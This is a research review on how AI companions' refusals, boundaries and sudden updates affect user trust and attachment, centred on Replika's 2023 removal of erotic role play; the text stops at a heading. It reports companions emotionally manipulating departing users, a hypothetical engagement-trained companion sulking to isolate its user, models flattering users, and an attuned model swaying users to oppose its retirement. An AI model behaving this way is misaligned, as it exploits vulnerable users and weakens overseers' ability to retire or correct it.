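# How Boundaries and Refusals Affect Trust and Attachment in AI Companions

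## AI companions, their boundaries, and how trust and attachment are measured

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell apps for this purpose. Replika, released in 2017, gives each user a single character with a name and an avatar, while Character.AI offers a large cast of characters. Other people use ChatGPT or Claude this way, though their makers sell them mainly as assistants for work and study. All of these products decline some requests. They may also have rules about sex or about claiming to be human, and their makers can change those rules suddenly. Researchers disagree about how such limits affect users, particularly whether refusals hurt people who have grown attached to a companion or protect them from relying on it too much.

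### Who uses companions, and who earns from them

Replika uses a "freemium" model, with free basic chat and a paid subscription for the rest. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the subscription costs $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers get voice calls and can choose their relationship with the companion, from friend to spouse. Roughly half of Replika's users are in a romantic relationship with it. Erotic role play was also a paid feature until the company removed it in 2023. A boundary on romance or sex can therefore restrict what the customer is paying for. Companion apps also typically make money from engagement, and De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that this gives developers a reason to build in features that make users feel responsible for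 the companion and reluctant to leave.

General chatbots have also become companions, mostly without anyone planning it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare the process to a friendship at work. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who provoked it, gets a warm reply, and comes back the next day with something more personal. The chatbot is available at 2 a.m., and confiding in it carries little risk of embarrassment. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a woman in Massachusetts who first asked AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food and by November 2025 was exchanging declarations of love with a customised Claude. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of the enormous number of interactions on the big general platforms.

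Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend heavily on how surveys ask. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". The polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 adults in May 2026 and kept the 1,000 who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes (Rainie and Husser, 2026, the report's methodology). More than a third of people under 50 qualified, as did about one in seven of those over 65.

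Amusement was by far the most common of the seven purposes, though, at 66% of the group. Only 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of adult internet users. These two uses are closer to what most people mean by a companion, and in a country the size of the United States, each percentage would still amount to millions of people. In the group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

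Figures for young people vary just as much. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, 13% used one daily, and 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for that purpose, though that question was narrower. Companies' own totals deserve the most caution. Replika claims more than 42 million users, according to Singapore Management University, while De Freitas puts the number at 2.5 million. The larger figure probably includes everyone who ever signed up.

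### Refusals, boundaries, removals and coldness

People often say that a companion "rejected" its user when they could mean any of four events.

A refusal is a single reply in which the system declines all or part of a request. Suppose a user asks her companion to write a threatening message to an ex-boyfriend, and it answers, "I won't write that, but I'll help you tell him how angry you are." The companion may still grant her next request. In partial compliance, a less obvious form of refusal, the system gives general information but withholds the risky detail without telling the user that it is refusing.

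A boundary is a standing limit on what a companion will do, say or claim to be. For example, a user who asks "Are you my girlfriend?" in the first week is told, "No, I'm an AI and can't be anyone's girlfriend. I do want to hear about your day, though," and gets the same answer in the sixth month. Because the limit is consistent, the user can learn it and decide early whether to live with it.

Behaviour removal is a company's change that stops a companion from doing something it used to do. For example, a man might end every evening for a year with a flirtatious scene, and his companion always plays along. One night it replies "let's change the subject", a line that De Freitas and colleagues record from Replika after its 2023 update. On its own, that reply would be an ordinary refusal, but here it is a removal because the companion had played along for a year.

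A companion can become colder without refusing anything. For example, a user writes that she got the job. In March the companion would have replied, "You did it! Tell me everything!" Now it replies, "Congratulations. Would you like help preparing for your first day?" Its boundaries may be exactly the same as they were in March. A companion can also be warm while refusing, like the one that would not be anyone's girlfriend.

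Real events often combine these changes. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) describes Replika users whose chatbot called their suggestions gross and distasteful after the removal, so they lost a behaviour and were treated unkindly in the same reply. A model replacement, in which a company substitutes a new model for the one a user has been talking to, can also change limits and tone at once. De Freitas and colleagues treat a colder style as a separate kind of change, but they expect it to do harm in the same way as a removal, through identity discontinuity, which is the user's sense that the companion is no longer the same one after the change. If users suffer after an update, it can be very hard to tell whether the new limit, the tone or the suddenness hurt them.

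### Trust in the companion and trust in the company

Trust is willingness to rely on another party. Users rely on an AI companion to give sound advice and to behave much the same from day to day. They also rely on the company that runs it to protect their chat logs and to avoid changing what they have come to count on, or at least to warn them first.

Companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's American survey were more likely to trust AI's advice than the company's handling of their conversations. Of these users, 46% had "complete" or "a lot of" trust in the information and advice they got from AI, but only 31% had that much trust that their conversations were private. Since 39% had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, at least some of them confided in it without much trust in the company that stores their conversations.

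Removing a companion's features can widen the gap between users' trust in the company and their trust in the companion. De Freitas and colleagues looked for anger, refund demands and mourning in Replika users' posts, and a person can feel both anger and grief. Someone who wants her money back and her old Replika restored has lost trust in the company but kept it in the companion. Conversely, a user may be content with how OpenAI handles her data but stop taking ChatGPT's advice about her marriage because it always sides with her. In the same American survey, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. Asking people only whether they "trust AI" doesn't separate these two kinds of trust.

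*The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* argues that attachment to conversational AI may form before trust, whereas the traditional account makes trust a condition of attachment. The bond may develop through the conversations themselves and then make people more willing to rely on what the system tells them. If so, a strongly attached user's trust is poor evidence that the companion is trustworthy.

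### What attachment means

Attachment is narrower than fondness. The theory began with infants and the people who care for them, and psychologists later extended it to other bonds across life. It holds that stress or discomfort sets off an inborn drive to seek out a particular figure who seems reliable or protective. De Freitas lists four markers of such a bond:

- Proximity maintenance is the wish to stay close, as when a user keeps the app open at work and returns to it before bed.
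- Separation distress is sadness, grief or longing for restoration when the figure is gone.
- A safe haven is someone to turn to for comfort after a bad day.
- A secure base gives a person enough security to go off and do other things, as when a shy user rehearses a hard conversation with the companion and then has it with his brother.

Users can become attached to a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found that some had formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities.

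Emotional dependence is reliance on a companion for emotional stability that is hard to reduce or that harms other parts of life. Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, distinguishes strong attachment from this kind of harm, because a person can feel close to a companion and grieve when it changes while still sleeping, working and seeing friends. General dependency on AI does not require a bond with a particular persona. For example, someone who cannot write a letter without ChatGPT may not care which version they use.

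### How researchers measure the bond

The most common instrument is a self-report scale, in which people rate a set of statements. Lakhan describes two. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's AI Attachment Scale has 15 items, was tested on 1,259 people, and divides attachment into emotional closeness, social substitution (AI in place of human contact) and normative regard (treating AI with respect or moral consideration). The division is useful because loneliness was associated with social substitution but not with the overall score. The Generative AI Dependency Scale, based on six studies with 1,333 people, covers preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. Scales like these can distinguish kinds of reliance that measuring hours of use would miss. They cannot show what caused the bond, and neither has a cutoff score for diagnosing illness.

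They also miss people who have stopped using the app. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users in early 2023, who on average rated the relationship's effect on their social interactions at 5.16 on a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). By design, the survey excluded anyone who had quit because Replika harmed them.

The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale measures closeness. Respondents choose from seven drawings of two increasingly overlapping circles, one for themselves and one for the other. De Freitas and colleagues gave it to 101 Replika users from Reddit forums, who also rated strangers, colleagues, friends, family, brands and apps. They rated Replika closer than a close friend, and only a close family member ranked higher. Because each person rates every relationship on the same drawings, a general tendency to give high or low ratings does not affect the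 ranking. However, the ranking does depend on the person's other relationships. These respondents felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so Replika's high rank may partly reflect weak ties to other people. De Freitas reports that ChatGPT users in a similar study ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. The scale measures only closeness, so it does not show where someone goes for comfort.

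Researchers can measure separation distress by asking people to imagine losing their companion. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine their companion, and then a favourite app, car, brand, game character, voice assistant and pet, ceasing to exist. They asked about disappointment before mourning so that people would not use the mourning questions to express annoyance. On a 100-point scale, anticipated mourning was 64 for Replika, 47 for a brand and 75 for a pet. Disappointment over Replika was no greater than over a favourite app or car, which suggests that users expected to feel something closer to grief than to irritation at losing a good product. However, participants were predicting their reactions to a loss they had not experienced, and the survey went out on Replika's official channels with its chief executive's help, so it probably reached more devoted customers.

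Forum posts record reactions to real losses. Researchers use software to sort each post by tone and main emotion, then compare the weeks before a change with the weeks after. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes the largest such effort, by De Freitas and colleagues, which covered 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums in the 30 days on either side of a major update. The posts are dated and unprompted, but they can't establish a diagnosis, and De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are a self-selected group and more likely to be heavy users. Post counts also don't show how individuals changed. In the group's earlier analysis of Replika forums, the count rose from 3,072 posts before the 2023 update to 9,721 after it. A larger share of unhappy posts could mean that regular posters became unhappier, or that unhappy people started posting for the first time.

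### The dispute over whether this is attachment

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions display all four markers of attachment. The evidence for proximity is the closeness ratings and interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily. The evidence for separation distress is the forum posts and the anticipated mourning. The evidence for a safe haven includes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Another study, however, found that daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. One six-week study found that students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university, and 18% of the surveyed teenagers had practised social interactions with a companion,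 but such studies rarely compare the companion with other sources of support.

A review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reaches the opposite conclusion. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the team examined what 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025 had measured, separating physical robots, scripted chatbots and newer generative systems. The team accepts that the bonds can be personally meaningful but finds that the evidence does not establish attachment in the strict sense. It also does not establish behavioural addiction, which would require lost control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm. The review's set of studies is not exhaustive, and the team had to rebuild it because the records of the original search did not survive. The review period also ended before the large study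 of forum posts appeared in a journal in 2026, though an earlier version had circulated since 2024.

Much of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. De Freitas draws evidence for the four markers from different groups of people (interviewees, forum posters and students). This makes a reasonable case that companions can serve each function for someone, but it does not show one group of users for whom the same companion serves all four, as a strict reading of the theory requires. Impram and Szabo therefore seem right that the proof is missing, but twelve mixed studies are weak evidence that the bond is something less than attachment. The gap matters less for the effects of boundaries, because the dispute is mainly about the secure base, whereas losing a familiar companion is a case of separation.

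Users' distress when a companion changes can also be explained without attachment. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role play to withdrawal, a pattern similar to behavioural addiction even if no clinician could diagnose it. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports research that attributes chatbots' appeal to their ability to grant almost any wish immediately, which has little to do with a bond. To distinguish attachment from missing the service, Lakhan suggests giving people who have lost a familiar persona an unfamiliar assistant with the same ability, memory and speed. If they settle in happily, they were missing the service, but if they accept only the old persona, attachment is the better word.

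## Three views of what boundaries do to users

People who use, study and regulate AI companions disagree about how boundaries affect a user's bond with a companion. Some argue that a boundary feels like rejection to someone who relies on a companion and can harm them. Others argue that companies create part of the bond for profit, so a companion should keep its boundaries even when users hate them. A third group worries less about the bond or the boundaries than about companies changing a companion without warning. Few writers hold only one of these views. Critics of companion design, for instance, also count sudden shutdowns among the harms.

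### Boundaries as rejection

Many people who hold this view are users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many people had grown fond of, protesters called its successors "cold" and "soulless" (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) traces their resistance partly to a bond with the model and partly to reliance on it for work. It also finds that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about autonomy and fair procedure. Protesters also discussed notice periods and users' rights to choice and access (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). In their view, a company had taken away something that adults had found helpful.

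Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, examine a narrower case, the psychological harm a chatbot causes when its safety rules make it suddenly break off an emotionally charged conversation. They call this Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm. It is "secondary" because it comes from the protective measure rather than the user's original trouble. Their main example is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social media app. The user had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning about trauma and self-harm interrupted the conversation, leaving the user distressed and disoriented.

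Ni and Yang begin their argument with people who confide in a chatbot because therapy costs too much or because they are ashamed to see anyone. The chatbot may be the only place where these people talk about their problems. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that is about a million people a week.

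The next premise is that confiding builds trust. A user who gets sympathetic replies comes to feel safe, whether or not the system feels anything. But safety filters react to signs of crisis, so a refusal often comes just after she has revealed the most, when she especially needs a steady response. Ni and Yang compare this to therapy, where dropping a patient without a transition counts as abandonment and breaches professional ethics. Such abandonment can revive old insecurities, especially in people with a history of rejection, trauma or depression. They conclude that a sudden refusal from a chatbot may likewise leave a user ashamed and less willing to seek help from people or machines.

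They do not conclude that chatbots should stop refusing. A clinician who restricts a patient during a crisis has not abandoned him, provided she explains what she is doing and stays with him. Ni and Yang want chatbots to refuse in the same spirit, and they propose a staged script called the Compassionate Completion Standard. In outline, it works like this:

- Before any crisis, the chatbot explains that it is an AI with safety rules and promises to tell the user if a topic runs into them.
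- When it detects a risk, it slows the conversation down instead of ending it, and acknowledges what the user feels.
- It explains the limit in plain words and takes responsibility for it. One sample line is "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you."
- It offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone the user trusts or a call to a helpline, and the user chooses.
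- It helps her plan the next step, checks that the plan suits her, and tells her how they can pick up the conversation later.

Ni and Yang leave the limit itself in place, so their argument is mostly about how a refusal is delivered. It lends little support to the broader claim that boundaries themselves hurt people. A kinder announcement would not have satisfied protesters who wanted GPT-4o back, because they objected to losing the model.

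The paper is also conceptual, as Ni and Yang acknowledge. They tested neither the harm nor the remedy, relying instead on users' accounts and the parallel with therapy. Someone who triggers a suicide filter was probably already in distress, so Ni and Yang call for studies that separate the effect of the refusal from existing vulnerability. They also want trials of whether the gentler script prolongs dangerous conversations. Ni founded a company that works on human-AI interaction in mental health, though they state that the paper promotes no product.

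Another problem, which the paper does not address, is that the script could strengthen the bond that makes a refusal hurt. One sample line includes the phrase "safe for both of us", as if the chatbot had something at stake, and the last stage encourages the user to come back.

### Boundaries as protection

Critics of companion design trace users' attachment to how companies design and market these products. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that giving a chatbot warmth and a personality encourages people to treat it as a social being. A policy paper from the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) says companions are "designed for attachment, not just engagement". *Counterfeit Companionship* (Public Citizen, 2026) argues that companies market companions as substitutes for human relationships, citing Character.AI's former slogan, "AI that feels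 alive". *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that many apps respond with emotional manipulation when users say goodbye.

The critics' next premise is that companies profit from the result. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity, though they accept that the apps may also provide cheap emotional support. The critics see no reason to trust a company to set limits that would help users leave if it earns more when they cannot.

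*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) develops this in the most detail. It traces traits that a companion might have back to possible causes and forward to possible harms. Suppose a company trains its companion to maximise time in the app, and the companion learns to sulk whenever its user mentions his friends. He sees them less to avoid the sulking, and after a year he has fewer friends. In the paper's terms, the cause is a badly chosen training objective, the trait is "high attachment anxiety", and the harms include lost autonomy and poorer human relationships. The paper analyses three other traits in the same detail: relationships that have no natural end, the risk that a company will discontinue the companion, and a tendency to make users feel protective of it. It discusses fourteen more briefly.

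Under their demanding definition, a companion harms someone if he ends up worse off than he would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely man might be happier with a jealous companion than with none and still count as harmed, because a companion that was glad to hear about his friends would have served him better. Evidence that companions relieve loneliness therefore does not settle whether they do harm in this sense.

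Justifying boundaries that users dislike requires one more premise. Knox and colleagues distinguish first-order agency, getting what one wants now, from second-order agency, which concerns what one wants to want. Their example is a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. Giving him one serves only the first wish. Similarly, a user who begs his companion to keep talking at 2 a.m. may also wish he slept more. If so, his irritation at being told goodnight is weak evidence that the companion was wrong to say it.

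Several of the traits amount to missing boundaries. A companion that tolerates abuse may teach its user to speak abusively to other people, so Knox and colleagues suggest temporary timeouts after abusive exchanges and a less engaged companion until the user tries to make up. "Unconditional amiability" means that the companion likes the user whatever he does. They distinguish this from flattery because the companion may still correct him and refuse harmful requests. But they suspect that endless warmth leaves people less able to bear friction with others. They also propose friendly boundaries. For example, a companion could tell a user who is going out to enjoy himself. For minors, they suggest that age-appropriate design may include disabling romance and sexual role play.

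Some lawmakers have reached similar conclusions. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* reports that under Chinese rules in force since 15 July 2026, AI tools may not "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction". In California, a companion chatbot must periodically remind users that it is not human, and companies must have protocols against content that encourages suicide. Knox and colleagues also mention a bill in the US Congress that would ban companions for minors.

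Critics can count users' protests as evidence for their side. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can influence its users until they oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. Knox and colleagues describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to switch off a companion even though they believe it is dangerous. This argument has some merit, but if critics treat contented users as manipulated and angry users as dependent, nothing users say could count against a boundary.

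The evidence is also weaker than the argument's confident tone suggests. Knox and colleagues present their causal links as hypotheses, and science fiction was one of their sources for harmful traits. AIBM says the risk seems concentrated among heavy users, who are often isolated, but isolated people may use companions more to begin with. Even if design does create dependence, boundaries might not reduce it, because people could become just as attached to a companion that kindly says no. A badly chosen boundary could also do harm. Under the timeout rule, someone who swears at his companion during a breakdown would face the sudden withdrawal that Ni and Yang fear.

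### Sudden change as the real problem

Julian De Freitas, the Harvard Business School researcher behind much of the work on Replika, told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se". A companion can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. In his view, the danger is that attached users become vulnerable to whatever the company does next. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises his distinction between secure attachment and a dysfunctional kind that can lead to anxiety. He thinks the dysfunctional kind may develop when a companion responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt update or when it replies badly to a mental health crisis.

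To explain why a software change would feel like losing someone, De Freitas and colleagues draw on research showing that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by deep traits, such as morality, personality and memory, than by surface features. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) adds a kind of threshold, in which users may tolerate a small mismatch but are more likely to conclude that the original is gone when an update disrupts several of the features by which they recognise a companion. They grieve and want it back only after reaching that conclusion. If this is right, users could be far more upset when a companion stops flirting than when it gets a new face.

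The other main premise is that companies have power over users' relationships with their companions. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "relational precarity" for the position of someone who invests in a relationship that a company can alter at will. It distinguishes technical continuity, where the service still runs, from relational continuity, where the user can still relate to the companion in the ways that sustained the bond. An update can destroy relational continuity even though the service still runs. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who try to protect themselves by writing behavioural instructions for their companion or moving it to another platform.

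Do and colleagues collected 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, ranging from complete shutdowns to shorter chat histories. Half had a safety or regulatory reason, so they do not expect companies to stop making changes. They ask companies to preserve whatever the change does not need to affect, to give notice, and to offer practical help such as temporary access to the old model or a way to export conversations.

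They then measured reactions to 19 of these events in about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, using unrelated forums to account for wider shifts in mood. Immediately after a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12%, though the data were also consistent with no rise.

The kind of change mattered more. When a disruption removed or sharply restricted something that had supported the relationship, the immediate shift in the odds of suicidal expression was about 46% higher than after other disruptions. When the company offered no practical help with the transition, the shift in the odds of loneliness was about 49% higher than when it did.

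These figures suggest that losing a familiar way of relating distresses users, and that companies can reduce that distress. They give weaker support to the idea that surprise is the problem. Immediate reactions were not clearly worse after poorly announced changes than after well-announced ones, although signs of depression grew faster in the days after the poorly announced changes. The analysis covered only 19 events, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and others in which a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, particularly among strongly attached users. The averages may exaggerate the harm of ordinary updates, because changes that left the companion accessible were included only if users had visibly complained about them.

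Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, accept that some endings are essential but object to those that give people no closure. They call Character.AI's ban on minors "much-needed", even though several users described it as "absolute hell". In posts from five Reddit communities, they found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. People who chose to leave may have been more ready to leave in the first place.

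A critic of companion design could reasonably reply that stability is worth little if the companion is bad for its user, such as one that is predictably jealous for years. De Freitas also points to causes other than updates. He told Boles that users' extreme reactions probably reflect both their own circumstances and the way companies design the apps.

### Where they disagree

Do and colleagues' collection cannot show whether users are harmed by a boundary itself or by its sudden arrival. In six of the 30 cases, a company narrowed what a companion would do or discuss while leaving it available. One was Replika's removal of erotic role play, and the others were restrictions on the scope of conversation. The company failed to give users adequate notice in all six, so distress afterward could mean that limits feel like rejection or that users can accept limits but not sudden changes.

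A fairer test would give one group a companion with the limit from the first day and impose the same limit on another group after several months. Both groups should suffer if the limit itself hurts, but the first should be largely fine if the harm comes from the change. The researchers would also have to track everyone who quit.

Views also differ on whether refusals reduce trust. Ni and Yang expect an abrupt refusal to make users trust the system less when they return, if they return at all. Critics of companion design worry instead that an agreeable companion wins trust it doesn't deserve. Both could be right, because a refusal may make a user trust the companion less while giving her better reason to trust it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users separate the companion from the infrastructure that runs it, so a user who blames the company for a refusal may trust the company less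 but still trust the companion.

The predictions about dependence conflict more directly. Knox and colleagues expect people to find it harder to leave a companion that is always available, never objects and never lets the relationship end. De Freitas expects reliable support to make at least some people more secure, and he sees inconsistency as a source of unhealthy attachment. A survey of current users cannot settle this, since the loneliest people may seek out the most permissive companions. Researchers would need to assign companions at random and follow people for weeks or longer. They should also expect users to differ, because the review Dolan describes found that involvement with chatbots varies widely.

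The last dispute is over whether training should follow what a user wants today or what she would later be glad to have had. It is about values as much as evidence. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) reports on a workshop that Stanford researchers organised with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Participants from universities, AI companies and civil society groups disagreed about how far to restrict erotic role play for adults, how much intimacy a companion should foster, and where protecting an adult becomes paternalism.

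One advantage of following users' current wishes is that companies can observe them. But Knox and colleagues note that even carefully collected ratings from professional raters push models towards flattery. Users' later wishes may be a better guide to their interests, but companies have to guess at them and could easily guess in their own favour. Later wishes are not always simple, either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who played a prince in an AI chat app, with a female knight who protected him. He noticed how much time he was spending there and deleted the app, and afterwards he felt empty and "broken". A model trained to please him in the moment would have learned to keep the game going. Training on his considered judgement might have produced a model that helped him stop sooner, but he does not say in his post whether he would have welcomed that.

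## Replika's removal of erotic role play in 2023

In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped the app's companions from taking part in erotic role play. It made the change worldwide without warning and reversed it for existing users seven weeks later. The episode is good evidence that a sudden change to a companion can leave people grieving, but weaker evidence about the effects of boundaries, because Luka also took away something people were paying for and had the companions turn users down.

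### From the Italian order to the fine

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reports that in 2021, two years before Replika removed erotic role play, some users said their chatbots kept trying to start sexual scenes after they had declined. Luka advertised "spicy selfies" as part of the paid version. In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, a Reuters story from March 2023, Tong describes a dispute over how deliberately the company had promoted sexual content. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said the company put more emphasis on it after realising it could bring in subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder and chief executive, disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. "We never promised any adult content," she said.

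Italy's data protection authority intervened because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), an emergency order made public on 3 February, says that new users gave only a name, an email address and a gender, and that the app did not block people who said they were underage. It also cites app store reviews in which users complained of sexually inappropriate messages. The authority told Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately and to report on its remedies within 20 days. It did not tell the company to remove erotic role play.

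Luka blocked the app in Italy. Within days, according to The Conversation, users in all countries began reporting that erotic role play had disappeared.

Accounts differ on why Luka made the change everywhere. De Freitas and colleagues treat it as a response to the Italian order, and Do and colleagues also attribute it to outside regulatory or legal pressure. Kuyda told Tong that neither the order nor investors had anything to do with it. She said she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards and allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance". But when Luka asked the authority on 31 March to lift the restriction, it listed its new limits on sexual conversations among its responses to the order, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). This doesn't prove that the order caused the removal in February, but it makes it hard to believe the two were unrelated.

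Most users learned of the change from their companions. Someone who began a sexual scene might get the reply "let's change the subject" or the line that Tong quotes, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Users could easily mistake Luka's policy for a partner's reluctance, because neither reply mentioned a company or a new rule, and the second implied that the companion had its own feelings about sex.

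The new filters were also erratic. Vice tested a Replika that mostly deflected sexual requests one day and suggested a make-out session the next. Some users said their companions no longer seemed to remember them. A Reddit account in Kuyda's name announced "additional safety measures and filters" without explaining what they were, and one user complained in an open letter that everyone was "speculating in the dark". Moderators of the main Replika forum posted links to suicide hotlines.

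Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose and considered her his wife. "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self," he told Tong. "And what breaks my heart is that she knows it." He sometimes caught glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again. He felt isolated because he did not know how to tell the people around him that he was grieving.

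On 24 March, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the old version. The only way to make up for users' loss, she wrote, was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* quotes her as saying the next day that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. The count was very early, and only about one user in eight was paying for Replika, so the low figure may not mean that few people cared. Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at 3 a.m. and was delighted, but then began to worry that she would become an obsolete model that the developers would forget. People who had joined since 1 February did not get the option, though Kuyda promised a separate app for romance.

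The Italian case continued for two more years. In June 2023, the authority suspended its restriction on condition that Luka introduce age checks and other safeguards, although Boles describes the app as still banned in Italy. In a press release of 19 May 2025 (Garante privacy, *AI*), the authority announced a fine of €5 million. It had found that in February 2023 Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, an adequate privacy policy and age checks. The fine did not concern sexual role play between a companion and a consenting adult. An appeal was pending at the time.

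### How much users had to lose

De Freitas and colleagues' preprint reports five main studies, and the first two examine how strong users' bond with Replika was. The first study produced the closeness ratings described earlier. Its 101 users also rated how satisfied they were with each relationship and whether they could count on the other party "when things go wrong". On all three measures, Replika's ratings fell between those for a close friend and a close family member.

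These users were unusually committed. Most (72%) had monthly subscriptions, and the largest group (37%) regarded their Replika as a partner. Users in romantic relationships with their Replika reported feeling closer to it than those who saw it as a friend. De Freitas and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by matching the sample's demographics to those of an earlier study, but people of the same age and sex can differ greatly in how much they care about an app.

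In the second study, 120 users answered questions about losing Replika and six other things, and only a pet ranked higher than Replika for expected mourning. One of the two mourning questions was whether life would have "less meaning" after the loss.

The same data also suggest that habit may explain some of the expected mourning. The number of hours people spent with each thing explained about 17% of the variation, while what the thing was explained about 6%. The survey can't show whether people grow attached to things because they use them often or use them often because they are attached. But Replika still scored high after De Freitas and colleagues adjusted for hours of use, so habit is unlikely to be the only explanation.

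### Forum posts before and after the update

The third study looked at reactions to the removal itself. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, covering every Reddit forum with "replika" in its name. They split the posts at 3 February and used two language models to label each one, first as positive, negative or neutral and then by its main emotion.

The forums went from about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update to about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day after it. Posts labelled joyful also became more common, but many of these were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting around the filter. The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier average on all but one day until the end of February, when the data stop, so the data don't show how long the reaction lasted.

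A forum might become gloomier in February for other reasons, so De Freitas and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the daily share of negative posts changed after 3 February 2023, then subtracted the change over the same weeks of 2022, when there was no such update. The share rose by 0.11, or 11 percentage points, in 2023 and fell by 0.01 in 2022:

0.11 − (−0.01) = 0.12

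By this estimate, the events of February 2023 raised the negative share by 12 percentage points. The share of positive posts fell by 9 points in 2023 but rose by 4 points in 2022, a difference of −13 points. The team also compared February with the "Ask Replika" update of June 2023, after which the negative share fell by 4 points. The changes in negative share after the two events differed by 15 points, which suggests that Replika users do not complain about every update.

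The calculation assumes that without the removal, the mood in 2023 would have changed as it did in the 2022 comparison period. That seems reasonable for seasonal changes. However, the Italian order against the app became public on the same day that the team used as its dividing line, and that news alone could have alarmed users. Subtracting the 2022 figure does not remove that effect. The statistical tests also treat each day as an independent observation, although arguments often continue into the next day, so the result is less certain than the test results indicate.

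Two of the researchers checked the software's accuracy by reading 100 posts it had labelled as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65. In 60, the writer linked the sadness to changes in Replika, and in 40 to losing the companion altogether. This is fairly good evidence that many people were grieving for a companion, though the software was wrong or overconfident about a third of these posts.

The evidence on mental health is weaker. De Freitas and colleagues searched for words and phrases such as "PTSD", "I want to die" and "I feel alone". These appeared in 4 posts (0.13%) before the update and 63 (0.65%) afterwards. The share rose fivefold but remained below 1%. Matching posts also did not necessarily describe a current problem, since someone could write "PTSD" about an old condition that Replika had helped with. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems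 such as depression, only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, and 32 of those blamed changes in Replika.

Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that matched the mental health search. Words such as "company" and "subscription" were also among those most strongly associated with negative emotions. These posts are a sign that users lost trust in Luka, though not necessarily in their companions. Butterworth, for instance, was overjoyed to have Lily Rose back but did not trust her developers to look after her.

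### Imagined updates

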